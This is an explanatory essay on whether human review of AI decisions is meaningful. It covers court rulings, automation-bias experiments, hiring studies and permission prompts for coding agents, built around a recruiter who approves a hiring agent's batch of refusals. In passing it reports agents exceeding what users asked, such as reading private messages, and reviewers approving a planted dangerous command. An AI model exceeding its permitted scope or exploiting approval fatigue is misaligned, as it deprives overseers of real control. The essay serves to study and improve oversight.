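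The argument is attractive because it concerns what the official knew rather than how long she spent. Suppose a council uses an agent to assess 300 requests for housing help, and an official spends a whole afternoon reading the agent's summaries. The summaries are clear, but they don't mention that the agent relied on a three-year-old web page about one family's income. Despite her afternoon of reading, she lacks information that matters. A court could ask whether she took reasonable steps to find out what the agent had relied on, such as opening the sources in a few cases.

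The duty may not require her to read much of the log, though. British courts normally let officials decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. An official could argue that nobody can read 12,000 steps. The duty also applies only to public bodies, so it wouldn't help someone refused by a private employer.

The nearest British ruling on modern software, *Bridges* (2020), involved a different duty. The Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force hadn't taken all reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, this breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their work affects groups such as ethnic minorities. The police had pointed out that an officer checked each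 match before anyone acted on it, but the court didn't think this was enough, since people can also make mistakes. A public body therefore can't use human review as a reason not to test its software.

### The recruiter and her 300 cases

None of these courts set a minimum review time or a required number of disagreements, but they repeatedly considered the same few facts about the reviewer. Most of those facts count against the recruiter who approves 300 outcomes in four seconds.

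A reviewer who approves decisions on 300 applicants with one click has about a hundredth of a second for each. Cigna's doctors allegedly took around 90 times as long per case, and Judge Drozd thought that even they couldn't oversee the software at that speed. An employer could reply that the reviewer knew the vacancy well and had approved similar batches before. That might explain a quick review of a clear case, but not deciding 300 different people's applications at once.

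The recruiter's authority is harder to judge from outside. Her job description probably lets her reject the batch, but the UnitedHealth litigation suggests that a court would also want to see how her manager treats her when she does. If the employer bought the agent to fill posts in two days and measures recruiters on that target, she may not be able to reject a batch in practice.

If the recruiter's screen lists only 12 names to invite and 288 to refuse, she can't see that the agent treated German as compulsory or confused one applicant with someone of the same name. Uber at least claimed that its staff investigated each accusation. The recruiter's employer can't claim this unless she can open the evidence and there is some record that she did.

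The recruiter's best argument is her expertise, because an experienced recruiter can judge a CV. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal would have wanted to know about that experience. But Cigna's reviewers were qualified doctors, and their training allegedly made no difference because they had no time to use it.

The record of her disagreements is the most ambiguous evidence, because a reviewer who never overrules a good system may simply agree with it. But if she has approved the last 20 batches, covering 6,000 applicants, without a single correction, a court would reasonably ask how she knew the agent was right each time. Notes on the cases she looked into would help her employer more than a few token reversals.

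The consequences of failing also depend on where she works. In the Netherlands, her employer would probably have made automated decisions under Article 22. In the United States, private employers usually haven't made applicants a promise like the one in UnitedHealth's sentence about physicians. But some advertise that "a recruiter reads every application", and an employer that uses the agent this way would be wise to remove that line from its careers page.

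The recruiter who reads all 60 files that passed an early filter is in a much stronger position, at least for those 60 people. She had time to read the applications, and her choice of 12 is evidence that she used her own judgement. But no court has yet said whether reading the files is enough or whether she must also check what the agent did in the 40 steps that produced them.

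## How often do people catch a machine's mistakes?

A recruiter can have the files, the time and the authority to disagree, and still approve a bad refusal. Whether she catches the mistake depends a lot on what kind it is. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked people to check figures that an AI had supposedly found in company reports. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of the mistakes that broke the rules of the task.

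### Why people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without checking whether its suggestions are right or whether it has missed something. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines the two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the machine didn't prompt her to.

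A recruiter makes an error of commission if she approves the hiring agent's proposal to reject an applicant for not speaking German, even though the job advertisement on her desk says German is only an advantage. She makes an error of omission if the agent merges the applicant's record with that of someone who has the same name, doesn't warn her that the match was doubtful, and she doesn't check. Most experiments test only errors of commission, probably because it is easy to count how often people accept a wrong answer.

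The evidence is mixed on whether workload explains both, though a recruiter with 300 files and a deadline has to save effort somewhere. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, reports that earlier findings on the effect of time pressure conflict, and that automation bias also appears when people have only one task. The difficulty of checking may matter as much as the number of cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI as its output gets harder to verify independently.

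People also trust a machine more when it is usually right, and this trust is mostly reasonable. If an agent is wrong about one applicant in 50 and each file takes three minutes to read, a recruiter finds one mistake every two and a half hours. If the agent improves to one mistake in 200, she has to read for ten hours to find one. Better software can therefore make reviewers worse at catching mistakes. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which more experienced recruiters gained from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was good, an effect he called "falling asleep at the wheel".

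That kind of trust doesn't seem to form instantly. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, and people treated the next seven much the same either way.

The effect of responsibility on how well people catch mistakes is harder to test. A recruiter who approves a machine's proposal may feel that she shares the blame with the vendor and the manager who bought the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. Many of the recruiters studied by Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) felt that their superiors had pushed them into using generative AI. The study also found that recruiters were losing skills, which would make it harder for them to notice the AI's mistakes.

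Disagreeing also usually takes more effort than agreeing. Beck and colleagues required some participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and those participants rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more mistakes but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't fall.

In a public office, disagreeing with a tool can take much more effort than typing a number. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined the public register entry for Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers. The entry stressed that caseworkers have the final say. A participant from a civil society group pointed out that it couldn't show whether they were short of time, or had to justify each disagreement in a report for quality assurance staff to check. This was a concern about what the register leaves out, not a finding about what caseworkers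 did, but having to write such reports would plausibly discourage them from disagreeing.

### Recruiters and biased advice

The study closest to the hiring example is *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Washington. It covers 1,526 rounds of CV screening for 16 occupations, completed by 528 participants recruited online. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two either black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, included to check that the participant was paying attention.

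Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. The researchers then showed them simulated AI recommendations with different amounts of racial bias. When the bias was moderate, about as strong as the team had measured in real language models, participants followed it almost exactly. When the AI recommended only white or only non-white candidates for a high-status job, participants favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time.

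Participants had roughly a minute for each serious candidate, about 50 times as long as Cigna's doctors allegedly spent on a claim. Even among those who called the recommendations poor, the chance of favouring white candidates for a high-status job dropped by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white candidates.

However, the candidates were equally good, so participants who followed the AI did not choose anyone worse, and there was no mistake to spot in any single CV. The bias would have become obvious only over many rounds, and each person did four. The study therefore shows how easily reviewers adopt a machine's preference when they have no strong view of their own. It is weaker evidence of whether they would approve the rejection of a clearly better candidate. Most participants weren't recruiters, although previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.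 Aylin Caliskan, the senior author, told the University of Washington (2025) that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" to get.

The team also reports that taking an unconscious bias test beforehand could raise the selection of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes by 13%. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because none of the individual comparisons behind the figure was statistically significant.

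Professionals behaved very differently in an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had done on a real task.

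One group decided without AI grades. Another saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals mostly used their own judgment. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, whether they had the fair version or the discriminatory one. They didn't follow the fair version more often.

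Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of the opposite, automation bias. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team that ran the project, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Its later summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), puts more weight on the finding that people followed fair and unfair systems equally.

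The discrimination still affected decisions. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. This can happen even if people ignore most of the advice, because a small but consistent bias adds up over thousands of choices. Participants didn't reject the AI's grade specifically when gender had changed it, which they would have needed to do to cancel the bias. In interviews afterwards, they said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for more guidance on when to overrule an AI.

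Real recruiters have done better in at least one workplace. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 candidate searches at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. The portal's software recommends 100 people for each vacancy, and a recruiter decides whether to look at the list before searching the CV database herself. The researchers divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so 1 means equal chances.

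| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, with no human | 0.70 |
| Recruiters choosing from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list and searched themselves | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched as well | 0.85 |

The recruiters clearly improved on the AI's list. But they chose when to use it and may have skipped it for particular kinds of vacancy, so the comparison between the last two rows is less reliable. A better gender balance also doesn't prove that they found the best candidates, and Jobindex doesn't know who got the jobs.

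The set-up helps to explain the result, because Jobindex's recruiters had to choose people, while the recruiter with the hiring agent has to object to choices it has already made. A Jobindex recruiter looks at about 106 CVs per vacancy, opens about 24, and builds a list of people to contact, so nobody hears from her unless she acts. With the hiring agent, 288 people receive refusals if the recruiter just clicks "approve".

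### Experiments with known mistakes

Mistakes are hard to measure in hiring experiments because nobody knows who would have been best at the job. This problem doesn't arise in tasks with a right answer.

Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people in the United States check greenhouse gas figures in ten tables from company reports. Some of the suggested figures were misspelt, some broke the rules, and some came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. Participants caught about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or category, and the correct figure was on the screen each time. Most people failed to recognise broken rules, which took more understanding, even though the rules were at the bottom of every page.

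The same lack of understanding led people to reject correct answers. In one table the AI's figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and 79% of participants rejected it. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence or because people were already trying. Participants who disliked AI caught more of its mistakes but also made more unnecessary corrections.

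Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six suggestions.

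Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. These scores are averages over six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the whole loss came from those three, the doctors lost about 28 points on each. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger still.

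Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the effect in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors a similar test with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in half the cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher. The result is encouraging, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light also works only if the other models detect the mistake, so doctors still rely partly on AI to decide when to distrust ChatGPT.

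Both trials used far more errors than a working system would produce, which could have made people better at catching them. Doctors who meet several bad suggestions in an hour may become suspicious, whereas a recruiter who meets one mistake in 50 files probably won't. But the trials could also have understated how many mistakes get caught, because written cases leave out the colleagues, patients and second looks that catch some of them in a hospital.

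Some groups resist wrong advice better than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with members of the public. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. These rates are shares of all cases, including those where the advice was correct, so they aren't directly comparable with the medical rates. The cadets were no more willing than the public to follow correct advice.

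### The earlier record

Aviation researchers had already found similar problems. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flight task, with or without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Students who had it missed events that it failed to announce, and students without it did better because they watched the instruments themselves. Some of the students with the computer also followed its recommendations when they contradicted both their training and other instruments that they knew were always right.

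*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced some of the worst figures. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so even they misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The AI was fictional, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep using a real one that was wrong 30% of the time.

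Explanations are a popular remedy, but the evidence for them is poor. McKnight's Senior Living, a trade news site, reports a study in which clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of cases correctly without AI. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points, a gain that could be due to chance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes another experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether or not they were right. But according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the line in a CV that mentions German would meet that condition, unlike a fluent paragraph about "overall fit".

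In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments that compared humans alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than humans alone but worse than whichever of the two was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to outperform the human alone when the human was stronger, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. This is a problem for using human review as a safeguard. If the hiring agent is generally better than the recruiter, her changes may make its results worse on average, even if she corrects some of its serious mistakes.

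An average like this isn't enough to decide whether to keep the recruiter. Lawmakers may want her there to catch rare gross errors, such as confusing the applicant with a thief of the same name, and accept slightly worse decisions in other cases. If so, someone should check that she catches those errors.

In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others asked for "meaningful" human input. Green argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed software, since an official is supposedly there to correct it, and that they shift blame from the people who chose the software to the official who uses it. He wanted agencies to show that a form of oversight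 works before relying on it.

Green's evidence supports the claim that oversight often fails better than the claim that it can't work, because some reviewers do catch mistakes.

### Reviewers who did catch mistakes

The best-known example comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. A tool gives them a risk score for the family. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied what happened when a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. The call screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, so they must have noticed that the score didn't fit the family.

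A later study of the same office supports this. It found that the gap between black and white children in decisions to investigate would have been 20% with the algorithm alone, but was 9% with the workers' judgement, according to a summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026).

Lee and colleagues also ran their own experiment at a selective American university, using 19,545 real applications. They built two equally good models that predicted admission on a scale from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and the researchers randomly chose which score the admissions officers saw. Showing officers the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

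The researchers conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. The result is a little less reassuring than that, because only about 4% of these applicants got in. An increase of 0.42 percentage points raises that rate by about a tenth, and the margin of error allows for an increase of about a quarter. Still, the officers didn't copy the scores the way the University of Washington's participants did.

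Other reviewers did better with AI than without it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt claims met the legal requirements for a judgment against someone who hadn't responded. An AI assistant that cited the documents raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut reviewing time by more than a quarter. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of an AI's responses. Cardiologists supervising the model usually identified them, and the combination made fewer errors overall.

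Expertise is part of the explanation, but the radiologists were experts too, and they also had the evidence in front of them. The difference may be that they were looking at the same image the software had supposedly read, so nothing on the screen was clearly better evidence than the software's result. The Allegheny screeners, by contrast, had heard the caller's account, which the score left out. The admissions officers had recommendation letters that neither model had used. The debt reviewers could open the AI's source with one click, so they could quickly disprove a wrong claim.

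These reviewers also had to decide each case themselves. At the university, no score automatically admitted or eliminated anyone, and the officers would have had to read the applications anyway.

The recruiter who approves the hiring agent's batch has few of these advantages, since most of what she knows about the applicants came through the agent. She could get information the agent never had by phoning a few of the applicants it marked for refusal, but she won't phone all 288.

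Letting people overrule a tool can also do harm. Lee and colleagues describe a study of bail in Kentucky, where a reform set a recommended default based on risk scores. Judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often for black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

### Why the override rate proves little

Regulators and courts can easily ask how often a reviewer overrules the machine, and a rate close to zero looks bad. On its own it says very little. Suppose three recruiters each review 1,000 recommendations:

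| | Anna | Beth | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations among the 1,000 | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong ones she overrules | 18 | 10 | 5 |
| Correct ones she overrules | 2 | 10 | 95 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Share of mistakes caught | 90% | 5% | 25% |

Anna and Beth have the same override rate, but Anna catches nearly every mistake and Beth almost none. Carol looks the most independent, but she wrongly overrode 95 good recommendations while fixing five bad ones. Nobody can tell from the override rate which of them is rubber-stamping unless they know how often the tool is wrong.

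In two studies, people corrected a machine but did so in the wrong places. The first, cited by Zhao and Wei, covered 15 service firms in which managers could overrule a hiring test. Managers who did so more often tended to make worse hires. In the second, an experiment by Sele and Chugunova that Lee and colleagues mention, human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

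When people agree with a tool, that doesn't prove it influenced them either, as the US Chamber of Commerce argued about Colorado's rules. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes one trial in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Lee and colleagues summarise a randomised trial of the same tool, in which giving it to judges had little overall effect on their decisions.

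One way to tell whether the agent influenced a recruiter or she already agreed with it is to ask for her judgement before she sees its proposal. If she wants to invite an applicant, then sees that the agent proposes a refusal and changes her mind, the agent has influenced her. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a standard measure of automation bias that uses this method to count how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide first also reduces over-reliance, so the measurement may itself improve the review. But it requires the recruiter to read every file, or at least every file in a sample.

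A more direct test is to put known errors in the queue. An employer could invent 20 applicants whom the agent's file wrongly marks for refusal, for example because it treats German as compulsory or cites someone else's dismissal, and 20 whom the file assesses correctly. It would mix these with the real files and count how many of each group the recruiter overrules. The correct files are needed because a recruiter who overruled every recommendation would catch every planted error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* says both must be measured together for the same reason. Airports have long tested baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

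*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44% of the errors, including 55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They rarely revised their own ratings afterwards, even when they had recognised an error. An employer running a similar test should therefore record what happens to the applicant, as well as whether the recruiter disagreed with the AI.

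A test with twenty planted errors gives only a rough answer. If the recruiter catches nine, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. Planted errors also have to resemble the ones the agent really makes, and an employer that knew all of those would fix them. Recruiters may look harder when they know they are being tested. The test also needs errors with a known right answer, such as a misread advertisement or a mistaken identity, and many hiring decisions have no known right answer.

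It is still much better evidence than a job description or an override rate. In a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, written while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Walter (2023) argued that regulators should require tests of human oversight. If the tests show that oversight doesn't prevent harm, he argued, nobody should rely on it.

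## Does approving an agent's steps work any better?

A recruiter who sees only a finished list of 12 invitations and 288 refusals has to catch every mistake at the end. Because an agent can pause between steps, the employer could involve her earlier. How much that helps depends on how often the agent pauses and what she sees each time.

### Five ways to supervise an agent

People who use agents at work tend to combine several kinds of oversight. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, the authors' employer. The developers set limits before the agent started, worked out a plan with it, watched it run and reviewed its work afterwards. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also recommends confirming individual actions that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual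 scope.

For the hiring agent, the main options look like this:

| Form of oversight | What the recruiter sees | What she can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The next step, such as "open this profile" or "send this letter" | That step |
| Approving a plan | The criteria and intended steps, before the agent opens any application | A bad criterion, for all 300 applicants |
| Approving a finished batch | The proposed invitations and refusals, usually with the agent's summaries | The letters, but not the searches and interviews |
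| Watching, with power to interrupt | The agent's screen or a running log | Anything the agent hasn't done yet |
| Checking afterwards | The log and the letters the agent has sent | The same mistake next time |

The best form of approval depends on the mistake. If the plan says "German: required", the recruiter can correct that line and keep the agent from rejecting anyone for not knowing German. But the recruiter can't tell from the plan that the agent will confuse an applicant with someone who has the same name, because the agent hasn't looked anybody up yet. The recruiter could catch that mistake when the agent asks to use the profile, as long as the prompt shows why the agent matched it to this applicant.

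### What users of coding agents approve

Most usage data come from software work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

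Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

Plans probably get more attention because they arrive once, in ordinary language, when changes are still easy to make. But users may also reject a plan because they have thought of something better, so the 39% doesn't measure how many mistakes they notice. Users don't always reject plans this often. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, describes another system whose engineers approved 82% of the plans it generated.

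### Fatigue or good sense?

Approving nearly everything can be sensible. If 99 of every 100 commands are harmless, someone who approves 97 is, if anything, too strict. A programmer who switches off the prompts may also be replacing one kind of oversight with another. Anthropic says in a summary reposted by CFA UK, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, that experienced users tend to stop reviewing each action and intervene only when needed. According to gu-log, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, which left people less to correct.

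The higher rate of interruptions fits this reading, but it is weak evidence that users are vigilant. Someone who approves each action can object at the approval prompt, so she has less need to interrupt. Anthropic also cautions, in an excerpt in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that part of the trend may just be users adjusting the product to their preferences, since manual approval was the default setting.

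Another explanation is that people stop reading. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study, several software practitioners said they skipped or gave up on reading the agent's reasoning because it took too much time or attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. The alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity treat approval fatigue as a core weakness of this kind of oversight.

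Anthropic also tested this directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue may explain that decline, but it can't explain most of the approvals, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already passed 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were also working in a test environment, where none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in human reviewers performing badly. Still, the independent developer Simon Willison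 accepts the basic point that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe.

Records of real reviewers are harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 people in public software projects over seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. The approval rate for human-written code in the same projects didn't rise.

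Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, reasoning that people with well-founded trust would approve more but keep inspecting as closely. This isn't convincing, because reviewers mostly comment on problems, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not directly measure code quality. Reviewers were also hardly approving everything automatically, since they withheld approval more than half the time.

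### What the prompt leaves out

A person can read an approval request carefully and still not have the information she needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows what went into the file several steps earlier can see the problem.

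In one test, 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's original instructions. With an ordinary prompt that briefly described the next action, volunteers approved 55% of the requests that broke instructions. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the original instructions and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. The median time per decision rose from 16.3 to 38.6 seconds, and approval of legitimate requests fell slightly, from 91.7% to 87.5%.

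A fourth version used the same facts as the log but stated the combined effect of the steps in one place. Volunteers who saw it approved 24.2% of the bad requests, though with only 20 people per version, the improvement over the log could be due to chance. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either version.

The hiring agent could easily produce prompts like this. "Send refusal to applicant 212" identifies the right person and the right letter, but it doesn't show the recruiter that the agent rejected the applicant for something done by someone else with the same name.

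In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went too far, and spent about 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or eight seconds each.

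Not every approval was clearly a mistake. For example, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while 35% let it read private messages. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant asked, they approved more of the unrequested actions than the first group had, so their overall blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower. Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison is less reliable than in a fully randomised trial.

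### Reading the log, testing the work, watching the screen

A full log gives a reviewer more evidence, but also much more to read. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three small studies of an agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three of those six participants noticed. In another task, the participant believed a log that recorded three items added to a food order, although the basket contained two.

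In the second study, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. Participants who saw a flowchart of the steps recognised 39% of the wrong answers, compared with 65% for those who saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. The third study tested an improved checklist linked to the log. Accuracy was 77% with it and 73% without, which isn't a meaningful difference in a study this small. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. A better display could therefore leave the recruiter making much the same mistakes but feeling more confident about them.

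Active checking doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of these 71 defects. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

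In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the supplied checks, but the extra work was often too general, such as running the same example again. In one task the agent's billing code ignored refunds. A test with a refunded charge exposed the defect at once, but a test with a cancelled charge did not. Similarly, a recruiter who opens a few CVs to confirm that the agent copied the job titles correctly hasn't checked whether it invented a requirement.

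The more skilled programmers fixed more defects, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. Programmers also spent longer on the tasks where they fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

Watching an agent live can help too. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, let people watch a browsing agent and take over when they wanted. Fewer manipulative website designs, such as pre-ticked boxes, worked on the agent when people supervised it, but the people's attention narrowed and their mental load rose. The agent must also be slow enough to follow, which would be difficult if an employer ran the hiring agent on dozens of applicants at once.

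A compromise is for the agent to pause for confirmation at a few points. In an experiment with 48 participants, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that intermediate confirmation cut the time to finish a task by 13.5%, and that 81% of participants preferred it to confirming only at the end. The time saving makes sense, because someone who corrects step 6 before the agent continues doesn't have to repeat the next 34 steps. But faster completion doesn't show that people missed fewer mistakes.

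None of these experiments involved an agent making decisions about people, and most participants worked in software or technology. Faulty code often fails visibly when someone runs it, but an employer may never learn that an agent rejected an excellent applicant. Intervening only when something looks wrong is therefore much riskier in hiring.

### Approving 12,000 steps in a day

If the recruiter had to approve all 40 steps for each of 300 applicants, she would face 12,000 prompts. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she could spend 2.4 seconds on each step, or 96 seconds on each applicant.

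The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues needed far longer. At their median speeds, 12,000 approvals would take about 54 hours with the ordinary prompt (16.3 seconds each) and about 129 hours with a full log (38.6 seconds each). Reading all 300 CVs would take her 15 hours, so the employer would save time by not using the agent.

A sensible employer would require approval only for steps that can end an applicant's chances or affect the world outside. Three such steps per applicant would mean 900 approvals, which would take just under ten hours at 38.6 seconds each. But someone has to choose those steps in advance. The agent turns "German an advantage" into a requirement before it opens any applications, so a list of risky steps per applicant could easily miss this one.

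Suppose one applicant's file contains three wrong steps, and the recruiter catches each of them 70% of the time. If the catches are independent, she finds all three about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so at least one mistake survives in about two-thirds of such files. The 70% rate may be too high, since the programmers fixed only 39% of the hidden defects. At that rate, she would find all three 6% of the time.

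The recruiter's chances of catching each mistake probably aren't independent, partly because her attention changes. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. If finding one mistake makes the recruiter read the rest of the file more carefully, she will find all three more than 34% of the time.

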